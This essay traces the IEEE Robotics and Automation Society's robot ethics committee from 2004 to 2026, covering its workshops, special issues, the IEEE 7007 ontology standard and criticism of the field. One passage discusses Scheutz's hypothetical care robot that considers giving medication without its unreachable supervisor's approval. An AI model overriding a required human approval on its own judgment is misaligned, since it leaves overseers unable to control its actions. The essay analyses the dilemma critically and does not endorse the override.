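# The IEEE Technical Committee on Roboethics after 2010: activity, influence and criticism

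## The committee up to 2013: workshops, a special issue and a change of name

The Technical Committee on Roboethics is a small volunteer group concerned with the ethics of robotics. It belongs to the Robotics and Automation Society (RAS), the part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for robotics researchers and engineers. IEEE is a worldwide professional body that also publishes technical standards. RAS set up the committee in 2004 and renamed it the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics in 2012. The committee restarted in 2024 after a long quiet period. A technical committee organises workshops and publications on one subject and has no power to make rules. RAS's *Technical Committees* lists 47 of them, and the RAS bylaws (2024) require a vice president to recommend each year whether to continue or dissolve them.

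According to *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010), the proposal for the committee came from a symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, chaired the meeting and introduced its key word, "roboethics", by which he meant the ethics of the people who design, build and use robots. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists attended alongside engineers. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found that some participants regarded their work as purely technical, some worried about short-term questions such as robots that help elderly people, and some worried about long-term ones such as the gap between rich and poor countries, according to *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005).

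Paolo Dario, Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie were the founding co-chairs. Veruggio became a co-chair later, according to the committee's description of itself in Capurro's *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011). The committee regularly held a workshop every second year at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the main RAS conference. These workshops took place in Barcelona in 2005, Rome in 2007 and Kobe in 2009. The Barcelona talks, listed in *Roboethics* by IRI, a robotics institute in that city, ranged from warfare to bionic systems and "artificial emotional creatures". The organisers of the Kobe workshop also wanted papers on jobs, legal liability and cleaning up nuclear waste, according to *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008), a notice on the Moral Machines blog.

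### The Shanghai workshop of 2011

The fourth workshop took place in Shanghai on 13 May 2011. Veruggio, of Italy's National Research Council, organised it with his co-chairs at the time, Jorge Solis of Waseda University in Japan and Matthias Scheutz of Indiana University in the United States.

In its call for papers, *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics* (2011), the IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics argued briefly that the subject had become harder. People who applied ethics to machines had mostly asked whether designers and operators should take full responsibility for what a machine does. But roboticists were now building machines that keep learning while they work. Nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do, which makes it awkward to blame designers for behaviour they could not have foreseen. The organisers added that robots were coming into closer physical and social contact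 with people, with effects that researchers did not yet understand.

They invited papers under ten headings. Seven covered applications or effects of robots: military robots, surgery and health care, service and companion robots, replacement of workers, children's relations with robots, liability, and the environment. Two were more technical and covered recent developments in human-robot interaction and the dependability of the machines. The tenth was "Robot Ethics", which the organisers explained in brackets as decision procedures or algorithms for moral behaviour. Robot ethics in this sense was thus one of several topics on the committee's agenda in the spring of 2011.

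One of the workshop's objectives was to develop rules for what the organisers called "roboethical quality insurance", to prevent unethical uses of robots. This was ambitious because the committee cannot bind anyone, so any rules would have been proposals that the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS) or a regulator could adopt or ignore. The committee later published a list of its activities on the RAS website, which includes ICRA 2011 but no rules that came out of it. The organisers' long-term aim of making robotics researchers more aware of ethical questions was much more realistic for a one-day workshop.

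### The special issue and its three levels

A month before Shanghai, the quarterly *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* published its first special issue on roboethics, dated March 2011. Veruggio and Solis edited it with Machiel Van der Loos. The committee lists the issue under publications by its co-chairs, which seems right, since committee members produced it and a magazine of the parent society printed it.

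Its seven articles dealt with socially assistive robots, the effects of robot companions on children and elderly people, an incremental approach to machine ethics, crime by remote control across borders, and the history of roboethics, alongside a literature survey by Łichocki and colleagues and a report on DustCart, a rubbish-collecting robot on trial in a small Italian town. The editors had many submissions and little room, and they preferred broad articles for newcomers. They left military robotics and biorobotics for future issues, though the survey touched on lethal robots. This choice is slightly odd because the committee's statement of its scope, quoted by Capurro, begins with the unintended use of robotics research in warfare and the preservation of human integrity in dealings with robotic and bionic systems.

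The lasting part of the issue is its editorial, *Roboethics*, by Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos. They thought the terminology needed clarifying because people were joining the debate from very different disciplines, and they distinguished three levels at which ethics and robotics meet.

The first level is roboethics proper, which is human ethics applied to robotics, as bioethics is ethics applied to biology and medicine. It uses familiar concepts, such as the dignity and integrity of the person and fundamental rights, and also covers the social, psychological and legal effects of robots. One question at this level would be whether a nursing home should hand part of its care to machines.

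The second level is a code of conduct that designers build into the robot's software. The editors gave "robot ethics" and "machine ethics" as its current names. The code is supposed to guarantee that an autonomous robot behaves acceptably whenever it deals with people or might harm people or the environment. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as acceptable, and the editors held that this decision belongs to roboethics. The robot remains a tool, unaware of the choices its makers put into it, so the makers bear the moral responsibility for what it does.

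They called the third level "robot's ethics", meaning the morality of a hypothetical robot that has a conscience, freely chooses its actions and can fully understand their consequences. In their view, only such a robot could be a moral agent or be said to have responsibilities or rights. They called the idea speculative and left it out of the special issue.

This scheme has the advantage of keeping responsibility in one place. If a care robot injures a patient, the manufacturer cannot point to the ethical code inside it and say that the robot made the decision. I think the scheme's weakness is that the editors said nothing about the wide range of cases between an unaware tool and a being with a conscience.

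John Sullins had argued in 2006, in an article whose abstract Capurro reprints, that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Sullins set three conditions: the robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition to do good or harm, and it behaves in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility to others. On that account moral agency does not require a conscience, and the editors' third level begins much closer to existing machines. A defender of the editors could reply that Sullins's second condition describes how people need to explain a machine, and that this is a poor reason to shift blame from the manufacturer to the robot. The editorial asserts that robots are tools but gives no argument on the point.

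### From "roboethics" to "robot ethics"

On 13 October 2012, less than two years after the editors had used "robot ethics" for the code inside the machine, the Administrative Committee that governs RAS approved a motion from Satoshi Tadokoro to replace "Roboethics" with "Robot Ethics" in the technical committee's title. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *2012 October Adcom Meeting Minutes* (2012) record a vote of 20 to 0. The motion was part of a consent agenda, a group of items that members pass together without debate, which also included a list of conferences and the co-sponsorship of a new journal. One member asked to take a proposal for summer schools off the consent agenda and discuss it, but apparently nobody wanted to discuss the name.

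The motion gives no reason for the change, and no public record of one is known. The most likely explanation is that many people already used "robot ethics" to mean the whole subject. Bekey (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, recalled taking part in a "Committee on Robot Ethics" two years before any committee had that name. Peter Asaro had used the phrase broadly as early as 2006, in another article whose abstract Capurro reprints. Asaro thought a good robot ethic had to cover the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the way people treat them.

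The emphasis may also have shifted. In June 2010 Veruggio, introducing the committee, had told the magazine's readers that roboethics is "not the ethics of robots nor any artificial ethics". Under the new name, the committee's page on the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society website describes robot ethics as an interdisciplinary effort to understand the ethical implications and consequences of robotic technology, particularly autonomous robots. That wording could also cover ethical rules programmed into robots. The contrast is only weak evidence of a shift, though, because the committee's older statement of scope had already mentioned "the robot-ethics concept", and the Shanghai organisers had asked for papers on moral algorithms before the name changed.

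Robot ethics, in the broad usage, is the academic field that studies ethical questions about robots. Machine ethics is the narrower attempt to build rules or moral reasoning into a machine so that it behaves acceptably. Roboethics, in the founders' sense, is still the ethics of the people who design, build and use robots.

### Scheutz and the care robot

Scheutz (2013) presented the renamed committee and its field in *What Is Robot Ethics?*, published in the magazine's December issue. Scheutz wrote that military robots had dominated the early discussion but that social robots had become an increasingly important topic. The article's central example is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home or in care.

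The patient has had a very bad night and is in agonising pain. The robot's goal is to minimise that pain, so it offers to help the patient find a more comfortable position in bed. The patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot must consult a remote human supervisor before giving any medication, but it tries repeatedly to contact the supervisor and fails. It can either leave the patient in pain or break the rule and give the medication. Scheutz adds that the robot has information that the medication is inconsequential in this patient's case, which might justify breaking the rule.

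Scheutz does not say which option the robot should choose. He asks what a human carer would do, whether robots should be able to override rules, whether they should have moral emotions such as empathy, and whether they need some general ethical understanding to guide their decisions and justify them afterwards. He expected robots with limited ability to make decisions to face many situations in which they would cause pain whatever they did.

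The dilemma is difficult mostly because the dose is described as harmless. If the robot's information is correct, the rule protects nobody that night and the patient suffers for nothing. But the obvious reason for a supervisor is that this information might be wrong, for instance because the patient took something else in the evening. If the robot may override the rule whenever it calculates that doing so is safe, it has, in effect, no supervisor in the cases that require one. Better planning could remove some of the dilemma. A second person on call, or a doctor's standing permission for a single dose, would settle many such nights in advance. Arranging this is a task for designers and care providers, so it belongs to roboethics in the sense of the 2011 editorial. It would not settle every case, since the second person may not answer either.

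The example is also a problem for the editorial's idea of a code that guarantees acceptable behaviour in all situations, because if both available actions are objectionable, a designer can expect at most a defensible choice from the code.

Scheutz acknowledged that nobody had conclusively answered such questions and that robot ethics had yet to develop an "integrated methodology" of its own. Philosophers and roboticists were publishing more on the subject, from different perspectives. Attempts to measure how people judge autonomous robots in ethical situations had begun to appear only recently.

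Scheutz wanted more of this empirical work, in addition to conceptual analysis, to find out how autonomous robots affect individuals and societies. With the care robot, one could test whether patients and nurses would trust a machine that had once broken the medication rule. Designers could learn from such a study what people accept, but not whether people are right to accept it, which is presumably why conceptual analysis is still needed. Scheutz also called for robot software that uses techniques from machine ethics to reason about ethics, so that a robot does not perform actions that are impermissible in a given context. Judging the context is the difficult part, since handing over the same pill is plainly permissible once the supervisor has agreed, but the dilemma is whether it is permissible when the supervisor is silent.

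By the time of the article, the committee was meeting philosophers and AI researchers at their own conferences as well as roboticists at ICRA. Its list of activities includes the 2011 conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy and the 2012 convention of AISB, a British society for AI research. The committee also hoped to hold a standalone international event "in the near future". Neither its list nor IRI's chronology includes a fifth ICRA workshop in 2013, when one would have been due under the two-year pattern.

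## From 2014 to 2026: a quiet period, an ethics standard and a restart

After 2013 the committee did very little in public for about ten years. Members who organised a workshop in 2025 acknowledged that the committee "has not been very active in recent years" and wrote that its activity restarted in 2024 (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation (WECRA)*, 2025).

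The committee's web pages also suggest a quiet period. Its list of activities, in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robot Ethics*, includes no event after 2012, and in May 2026 it still listed Scheutz's December 2013 article as forthcoming. The main page dates the committee's founding to "almost a decade ago in 2004", so the text must be from about 2013, and it was still online in September 2025. Volunteers often neglect websites, so outdated pages alone would prove little, but these are consistent with what the members wrote.

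Roboticists continued to discuss ethics at ICRA in the meantime. The 2014 conference had a workshop on military robotics and its legal and ethical questions, though it is unclear whether the committee was involved. Another group planned a workshop on robot dystopias for 2020, sponsored by a different RAS technical committee, on human-robot interaction and coordination, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Call For Abstracts* (2020). *Against robot dystopias* contains the organisers' list of related events, which includes no ICRA workshop on roboethics, under that name, after 2011. No event that the ethics committee itself organised between 2014 and 2023 is known.

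The committee survived the society's yearly reviews, which is slightly surprising. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS Virtual AdCom Meeting* (2025), RAS officers reported adding a retirement process for technical committees to the bylaws only in March 2025, after this committee had restarted.

### IEEE 7007, an ethics standard from another part of the society

The main RAS work on ethics in these years was a technical standard, IEEE 7007-2021. It is an ontology for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems, meaning a formal, machine-readable list of the kinds of things in that domain and the relations between them. IEEE approved the project in May 2017 and the finished text in September 2021, and published the standard that November, according to IEEE (2021).

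The RAS Standing Committee for Standards sponsored the standard, not the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics. Edson Prestes, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, chaired the working group that wrote it and is now also a co-chair of the restarted technical committee. His role in both is no reason to credit the committee with the standard, since he and the working group wrote it while the committee was quiet. *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2021) explained that the project came out of the IEEE Global Initiative, a wider programme on the ethics of autonomous systems.

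The working group wanted engineers, lawyers and ethicists to use each term with the same meaning, and it wanted software to be able to reason with the definitions. It therefore defined the terms in a formal logical notation and added plain-English explanations, diagrams and four example uses. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes the result in detail. It is an insiders' account, since the group's chair and vice-chair co-wrote it.

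The standard has a top-level ontology and four subject ontologies. The top level contains only the basic categories that the others need. Physical entities exist in space and time, while abstract entities, such as descriptions and properties, do not. A situation is a part of reality that some agent can perceive. An event is part of a longer process. Methods and plans are abstract entities, and so are norms and ethical theories, which the group treats as kinds of method.

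The standard centres on its ontology of norms and ethical principles. A norm is a rule or law about how agents should or should not act, and an ethical theory prescribes norms. An agent, which may be a person or a machine, perceives a situation, selects a plan from a set that an ethical theory constrains, and carries it out. Houghtaling and colleagues apply this even to a simple industrial robot that halts as soon as it detects movement in its working area, and say that its designers have implemented a duty-based ethics in its code. This is a very broad use of "ethics", since by the same reasoning a lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger also has an ethical theory.

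The data privacy ontology contains terms for people, their data and the organisations that handle it. In these terms, a patient who emails a medical record to a hospital on admission is a person who consents to share personal data with a controller under an access policy. The group kept these terms general because privacy law varies from place to place and changes quickly. It also warned users that they remain responsible for following the law.

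The group's work on transparency and accountability defined what it takes to explain a machine's behaviour. Suppose a head nurse asks a delivery robot why a patient's medicine did not arrive. The nurse is the audience and the missing medicine is the transparency concern. The robot selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how. It can use data about itself, such as a record that another nurse cancelled the order, or data about the outside world, such as the medicine being out of stock. It can also say where the data came from, so the nurse can judge how far to trust the explanation. The same scheme covers a human designer who answers a regulator's questions about a robot.

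The last ontology deals with ethical violations. A monitor, which may be a person, another robot or a component of the same robot, detects that an agent has broken a norm. Somebody with authority then assigns responsibility and must state the grounds, such as what caused the violation and what duties each party had. In Houghtaling and colleagues' example, a care robot fails to dispense medicine on time and a human operator notices. Responsibility goes to the company that designed the robot because an incorrectly assembled component caused the malfunction.

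### The care robot in the standard's terms

Scheutz's care robot, which cannot reach its supervisor while a patient is in agony, is a good case for illustrating this vocabulary. Neither Scheutz nor the working group described the case in these terms.

The robot is an agent in the role of caregiver, which obliges it to protect the person who depends on it. The situation consists of the patient's pain, the request for medication and the unanswered calls. The robot's repertoire has at least two plans, to keep calling and to give the medication. One norm requires the robot to relieve pain and another forbids it to give medication without approval, so each plan violates a norm. This is an ethical dilemma under the standard, which defines the term as a case where norms conflict or no available choice is clearly acceptable.

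The designer can also attach a justification, called an action rationale, to each plan. The rationale for giving the medication might be the relief of suffering, or the patient's autonomy, since the patient asked for the drug. The rationale for waiting might be the patient's safety, because the robot's information could be wrong. Houghtaling and colleagues use autonomy as the rationale in a related case, where a robot accepts an elderly person's refusal of a medicine. But autonomy supports a refusal much better than a request, because patients can generally turn down a drug but not prescribe one for themselves.

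The standard's vocabulary is more useful the next morning. A nurse finds a violation whichever plan the robot followed, and can ask for an explanation, which should include the robot's call log and the supervisor's absence. The nurse's employer then has to ask who is responsible, and may well conclude that the fault lay with whoever arranged for only one supervisor. The standard has separate terms for which rule the robot broke, what caused the violation and who is responsible, because accident investigators can easily confuse these questions.

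None of this settles which plan the robot should have selected. Houghtaling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard prescribes no particular norms or ethical theories and does not define how to build a system. Designers have to supply the norms and decide which takes priority. Their list of questions that software built on the ontologies could answer is less careful, because it includes what dilemmas a system faces "and how to address them". Such software could plausibly find a dilemma, but it could resolve one only if somebody had added a rule for doing so.

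Their worked example has the same limitation. A robot advises a rescue team during a flood under two norms. The team must send emergency services to any area at high risk of flooding, and it must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. In software, the prohibition becomes a rule that disables any evacuation whose destination is "unsafe". This works as long as one safe destination exists. If every area within reach is unsafe, the rule disables every evacuation, even when staying put is the most dangerous option. The designers would need a further norm about lesser evils, which the standard does not provide.

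### Where the standard does take a side

The working group took a position on responsibility. Under its axioms, an autonomous system cannot be held responsible for breaking the law, and a system that acts alone cannot be held responsible for breaking any norm. Prestes and colleagues explain that a system can share responsibility for an ethical violation only if it belongs to a human-directed team and its action caused the violation.

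Houghtaling and colleagues defend the restriction on legal and ethical grounds. Legal rules address human conduct, and machines have no legal personality. Companies have it only because people work within them and represent them. The ethical argument is that a machine cannot distinguish right from wrong and that no sanction would affect it. Since humans design, build and deploy these systems, there is always somebody else to hold responsible.

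This position is close to that of the committee's 2011 editorial, which treated robots as tools and left responsibility with their makers, but it adds the argument the editorial lacked. The exception for teams seems inconsistent with it, because a machine with no moral agency of its own does not acquire any by joining a rescue crew. Perhaps the group only wanted to record that the machine played a part in what went wrong, but the standard already has a separate category for causation. Anyone who thinks, as Sullins does, that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person would have to change the axioms before using them.

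### An award, and how much the standard has been used

The IEEE Standards Association gave the working group its Emerging Technology Award in 2021 "for developing an innovative ontological standard on the ethics of artificial intelligence". The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's announcement, *RAS Standard receives IEEE-SA Emerging Technology Award!*, lists possible uses for the standard: teaching ethical design, training officials, supplying definitions for public policy, helping states cooperate, and building the ontology into machines. The technical committee's own list of activities includes no award.

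There is less evidence that people use the standard, and much of it comes from those who wrote it. Prestes and Michael Houghtaling, one of its technical editors, published a column on its influence on geopolitics in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2025). They wrote that people had promoted and cited it well beyond the usual settings for technical standards. But citation is a weak form of influence, because a diplomat can cite a standard without any robot changing as a result. There is also a technical obstacle, because Houghtaling and colleagues expect many developers to work in OWL, a common ontology language that is less expressive than the standard's logic. Any translation of the axioms into OWL is therefore approximate. They also expected the ontologies to be better validated only after people had built and deployed applications.

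The working group has begun a follow-on project, P7007.1, a set of ontologies for classifying the risks of AI systems before, during and after deployment. It covers software that controls no robot as well as AI that is part of a robot's control system, so the group has moved beyond robotics. In late November 2026, IEEE still listed it as an authorised project, not a finished standard. The same RAS standards committee sponsors P7008, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. It deals with "nudges", meaning open or hidden attempts by a machine to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. IEEE approved that project in June 2017, a month after the one for IEEE 7007, and it also remains unfinished.

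### The restart

Jim Torresen of the University of Oslo led the technical committee's restart as its corresponding chair. The contact details in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robot Ethics* list the other co-chairs as Yueh-Hsuan Weng of Tohoku University in Japan, Praminda Caleb-Solly of the University of Nottingham in Britain, and Prestes.

A full-day workshop on robot ethics took place at ICRA on 13 May 2024. The description by ICRA (2024) does not name the committee as organiser, but other evidence suggests a connection. The committee reused most of the description for its own workshop the next year, and the 2024 organisers were already planning the magazine issue that the committee's chairs later edited. The organisers wanted to raise awareness of ethical, legal and user perspectives on robot assistants, and they required no knowledge of ethics from participants.

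The topics had changed since Shanghai in 2011. Military robots and algorithms for moral behaviour were gone, and ICRA's call for papers concentrated on robots in homes and health care, with privacy, security, safety and accessibility as the main concerns. About half of the topics were ordinary engineering, such as multi-sensor fusion, emotion classification and smart homes. This probably made it easier for roboticists to take part, but it risked admitting papers with little ethics in them.

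The committee's next workshop took up the morning of 21 August 2025 at CASE, an automation conference in Los Angeles. This time the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society named the committee as organiser. The members added job losses and workers' mental health to the agenda, which suited an audience of automation engineers, and they hoped to recruit new members. Some of the reused text was out of date and described the European Union's AI Act as a recent proposal, although the Act had been law for a year.

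The clearest product of the restart so far is a special issue on robot ethics, which the society's magazine published in December 2025, almost fifteen years after the first one on roboethics. The committee's four chairs guest-edited it with the roboticists Cecilia Laschi and Lydia Kavraki. The introduction, *Robot Ethics* (Torresen, Laschi and colleagues, 2025), starts from the fact that robots are moving out of laboratories and factories into homes, workplaces and public places.

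One article in the issue, *Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, dos Reis and colleagues, 2025), presented a system based on IEEE 7007 for industrial cells, the enclosed work areas in which factory robots operate. Houghtaling and colleagues had hoped for applications of this kind. But Prestes co-wrote the article, so it does not show that engineers without a connection to the working group have taken up the standard.

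The ICRA workshop returned in Vienna on 1 June 2026 with almost the same list of topics. The organisers planned a book of extended papers with Springer. ICRA (2026) allowed authors to use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT for parts of the text if they disclosed this. They could not list a tool as an author or submit sections written entirely by one. No later committee event in 2026 is known.

### Ethics elsewhere in the society in 2025

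The Robot Ethics Forum at ICRA in Atlanta on 20 May 2025 is easy to mistake for one of the committee's activities. The afternoon session was about robots as tools of surveillance and their effects on labour. Ayanna Howard introduced it and Tom Williams moderated the panel. The speakers were to discuss what engineers could do about these problems, both through technology and as citizens. The programme, ICRA's *Robot Ethics Forum* (2025), names no organiser and does not mention the committee or any of its four chairs.

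The other is the work of the RAS Human Rights and Ethics Committee, a separate body that had also gone dormant. It had dealt with ethical problems at work, which IEEE already handles centrally. In March 2025 Ludovic Righetti, an RAS officer, proposed to the society's Administrative Committee that the ethics committee instead promote ethical practice and monitor the misuse of robotics. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society recorded that some members in the discussion wanted the ethics committee to educate roboticists, not judge them.

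The Administrative Committee agreed to the change on 24 May and renamed the body the Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS AdCom Meeting* (2025). The renamed committee's mission now includes human rights, peaceful applications and fair access to robotics. It must also watch for civilian research with military uses and propose remedies, which may extend to policy advocacy. It reports to the society's president and presents its work to the Administrative Committee at least once a year.

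This gives the renamed committee a more direct route to the society's leadership than a technical committee has through its workshops. It also gives the committee the subject of military uses, which used to be the roboethicists' first concern. The minutes of the two meetings contain no mention of the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics in connection with the change.

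## How far the committee made robot ethics an academic field, and the criticisms of that field

The committee was busiest between 2004 and 2013, so any claim that it made robot ethics an academic field must rest mainly on its work in those years. Several other groups worked on the same questions then, and some people, most obviously Gianmarco Veruggio, belonged to more than one of them.

According to Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, two years before the Sanremo symposium. The committee grew out of that symposium, so it created neither the meeting nor the word.

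The roboethics roadmap was also a separate project. The European Robotics Research Network funded it in 2005 and the School of Robotics in Genoa coordinated it, according to Veruggio and Operto's 2006 article in the *International Review of Information Ethics*. About 50 researchers from the sciences and humanities met for a week of debates in February 2006, according to IRI, the Barcelona robotics institute. They set out the ethical questions that robotics was likely to raise over the next ten years, but issued no declaration of principles because they did not think they were entitled to. The committee became involved in 2007, when Veruggio presented the finished roadmap at the committee's workshop in Rome.

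Machine ethics began among AI researchers. In 2004 the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Harris reports the philosopher David Gunkel's view that this paper launched the field, although J. Storrs Hall had already used the phrase in 2000. The association held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. In the same passage, Harris credits roboethics to Veruggio and the symposium on that subject, and does not mention the committee.

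Peter Asaro's 2006 proposal for robot ethics was another independent starting point. It appeared in the same journal issue as Veruggio and Operto's article, which confined itself to the people who design, make and use robots. Asaro instead wanted to study robots as socio-technical systems, meaning machines together with the people and institutions around them, and suggested a continuum between amoral machines and fully autonomous moral agents. According to the abstract that Capurro reprints, Asaro thought legal theory would often help more than moral theory with questions of responsibility, since the practical aim was to prevent harm and to stop people from unjustly escaping blame. His proposal covers the middle ground that the committee's 2011 editorial left out, and it is closer to what "robot ethics" means today.

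The founders wrote much of this early history themselves, including Veruggio's accounts of 2005, 2006 and 2010. Later overviews are less independent than they look, because both IRI and *Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects* repeat versions of the founders' three levels and of Daniela Cerqui's classification of roboticists by their interest in ethics. Capurro gives the committee much less space, as one entry in a long list that includes European research projects, journal issues and a machine ethics group.

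Another entry in Capurro's list, ETHICBOTS, may reflect the committee's influence. This European project ran from 2005 to 2008 and studied the preservation of human integrity and the responsibility for possibly unintended uses in warfare. The committee's statement of scope, which IRI dates to 2004, lists almost the same two concerns. The project's concerns may have come from that statement, but it is at least as likely that some of the same people shaped both, since Italians were prominent in the committee and the project held its first meeting in Naples.

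The committee deserves credit for giving the subject a regular place at ICRA, where roboticists who didn't read philosophy journals could come across it, and its members produced the 2011 special issue. This work helped make the field known within the robotics profession, but the name, the roadmap and the rival research programmes all came from elsewhere.

### Citations and later institutions

An earlier literature review had collected 294 publications on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration, and Harris searched the 270 whose full text was available. Harris's counts of people's names exclude each person's own publications.

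| Search term | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Robot ethics" | 91 | 33.7% |
| "Machine ethics" | 70 | 25.9% |
| Anderson | 59 | 21.9% |
| "Roboethics" | 38 | 14.1% |
| Asaro | 30 | 11.2% |
| Veruggio | 21 | 7.8% |

"Robot ethics" appears in more than twice as many publications as "roboethics". This difference does not measure the committee's success, because Asaro and others were using "robot ethics" years before the committee adopted it in 2012. The figures for individual people are a little more informative and suggest that writers in this literature turned to Asaro somewhat more often than to Veruggio.

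The counts are rough because Harris did not check individual hits by hand, Anderson is a common surname, and a title in a list of references presumably counts as much as a page of discussion. The sample is also poorly suited to judging the founders, because Veruggio and Operto had set robot rights aside as premature, which gave later writers on the subject less reason to cite them. A sample of papers on care robots or military drones might produce a different ranking.

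Veruggio's 2010 article, which introduced the committee to readers of the society's magazine, has a modest 15 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, according to the repository of Veruggio's institute. This count is a better measure of the article's influence than of the workshops' influence, because people who picked up an idea at a workshop had no particular reason to cite the article.

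Later institutions do not obviously trace their origins to the committee either. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Noel Sharkey founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a non-profit organisation in the Netherlands. They give the founding date as 2016, while IRI gives 2015. *Special issue on Responsible Robotics* (van Wynsberghe and Sharkey, 2020) mentions a summer school, some workshops and a 2009 article as recent work on the topic, but not the committee. This introduction is only two pages long, so the omission proves little. However, Matthias Scheutz, a former co-chair of the committee, co-wrote one of the articles in the issue.

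We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy, started at the University of Miami's law school in 2012. Robophilosophy started at Aarhus University in Denmark in 2014. Ljungblad, who studies human-robot interaction in Gothenburg, describes it as a venue where philosophers, social scientists and engineers discuss social robots. IRI lists both conferences in the same chronology as the committee's workshops but does not present either as their successor. The conferences may have drawn some of the workshops' audience, because they started just as the committee's workshops at ICRA stopped.

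### Doctoral students in Genoa

Genoa, where the School of Robotics is located and Veruggio worked for Italy's National Research Council, is a good place to look for any effect on working roboticists.

For *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024) invited 29 first-year doctoral students from the University of Genoa's robotics department, and 21 took part. The students read an interactive online story about a university engineer who takes company-funded drones to the site of an earthquake. At up to four points, they wrote down whether they saw an ethical concern and, if so, what it was. Their earlier choices determined which scenes they saw, so all 21 saw the first and last scenes, 13 saw the second and only five saw the third.

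In the first scene, the company is pressing for the drones to be used in real rescue missions, although they still have battery and usability problems. Twenty of the 21 students saw an ethical problem, and all 20 mentioned risk or safety. Only four mentioned the pressure from the funder.

In the second scene, the engineer admits to the rescue commander that the team has little experience landing on water. Nine of 13 students found this ethically problematic. Some of the others thought it was enough that the commander knew the facts and could decide. In the third scene, an engineer who has forgotten the spare generators considers borrowing one from the firefighters. Two of the five students who saw this scene objected.

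The last scene concerns film of casualties and a plan for a press release about the drones. Nineteen of the 21 participants saw an ethical issue in it, but ten of them only repeated the scene's own statement that the team must protect civilians' privacy. Seven criticised the press release as self-promotion or a waste of time.

These students were good at noticing physical danger and much worse at noticing problems caused by money or unreliable colleagues. Even these results may overstate their ability. Battistuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that asking about an "ethical" concern may have prompted people to find one, and the students had just read a short explanation of what an ethical issue is.

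The study does not directly test the committee's influence, because nobody asked the students whether they had heard of it. Battistuzzi and colleagues cite the committee's web page for the point that robotics raises urgent ethical questions. They consulted the page in 2022, when the committee was inactive, so it still had some use as a reference. Few of the students had any previous training in ethics: three according to the text, four according to the table of participants. That is a poor figure for a city so closely connected with roboethics, although first-year students may well have taken their earlier degrees elsewhere.

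### Was the field too speculative?

Ljungblad, Nylander and Nørgaard (2011), in *Beyond Speculative Ethics in HRI?*, distinguished robot ethics that starts from philosophical ideas about designs that might exist in future from robot ethics that starts from data about robots people actually use. They objected to treating "robots" as one fairly uniform group with one general ethics. They argued that people who reason about robots in general may end up worrying about things that are not feasible or realistic.

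Writing on robot ethics often draws on science fiction. Veruggio and Operto introduced their subject in 2006 by forecasting that humanity would live alongside "the first alien intelligence we have ever come into contact with". They also asked whether Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could become the real ethics of robots. In Harris's sample, 71 publications mention Asimov, nearly twice as many as use the word "roboethics", though some science fiction is to be expected in a literature about robot rights. Ljungblad and Gamboa, in *Critical Perspectives in Human–Robot Interaction Design*, argue that myths from popular culture affect how scholars study human-robot interaction, as well as what the public believes.

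The founders had a partial answer from the start. Veruggio and Operto limited the roadmap to about ten years and left out robot consciousness, free will and dignity as premature. The editors of the 2011 special issue likewise excluded robots with a conscience, and they included a report on a robot in a real town.

Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011) described the trial of the rubbish-collecting robot DustCart, which ran in the medieval town of Peccioli from 15 June to 7 August 2010. Residents called the robot to their door, chose the type of waste on a touch screen and put their bag inside. DustCart then drove the bag to a discharge site along public streets shared with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The trial had 35 users, from an area with 110 households and businesses. The robot worked for 454 hours without an accident, made 382 collections and carried about 560 kilograms of rubbish.

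The difficulties were mostly legal. DustCart had no human driver, so the compulsory insurance for road vehicles could not cover it. The team eventually found a policy for an extra premium of about 800 euros, but the policy did not cover damage to the robot. The robot's place in the traffic code remained unresolved, and the arrangements in Peccioli were valid only for a temporary test. To address privacy, the team put up signs warning people about the robot's cameras.

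The town prepared residents with two public meetings and a press campaign. Some doubters changed their minds when somebody reminded them of Oscar, a dustman who used to collect rubbish in a truck whenever residents called him. A philosopher thinking about robots in general would have been unlikely to predict that memories of a dustman would influence residents, though a lawyer might have predicted the insurance problem.

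DustCart is good evidence that the field did not deal only in fantasies. It also supports Ljungblad, Nylander and Nørgaard, because the useful findings came from one particular machine in one particular place. But it was an easy test, since the users were volunteers, and Salvini and colleagues admit that conditions were partly controlled and the trial was too short to reveal problems such as vandalism.

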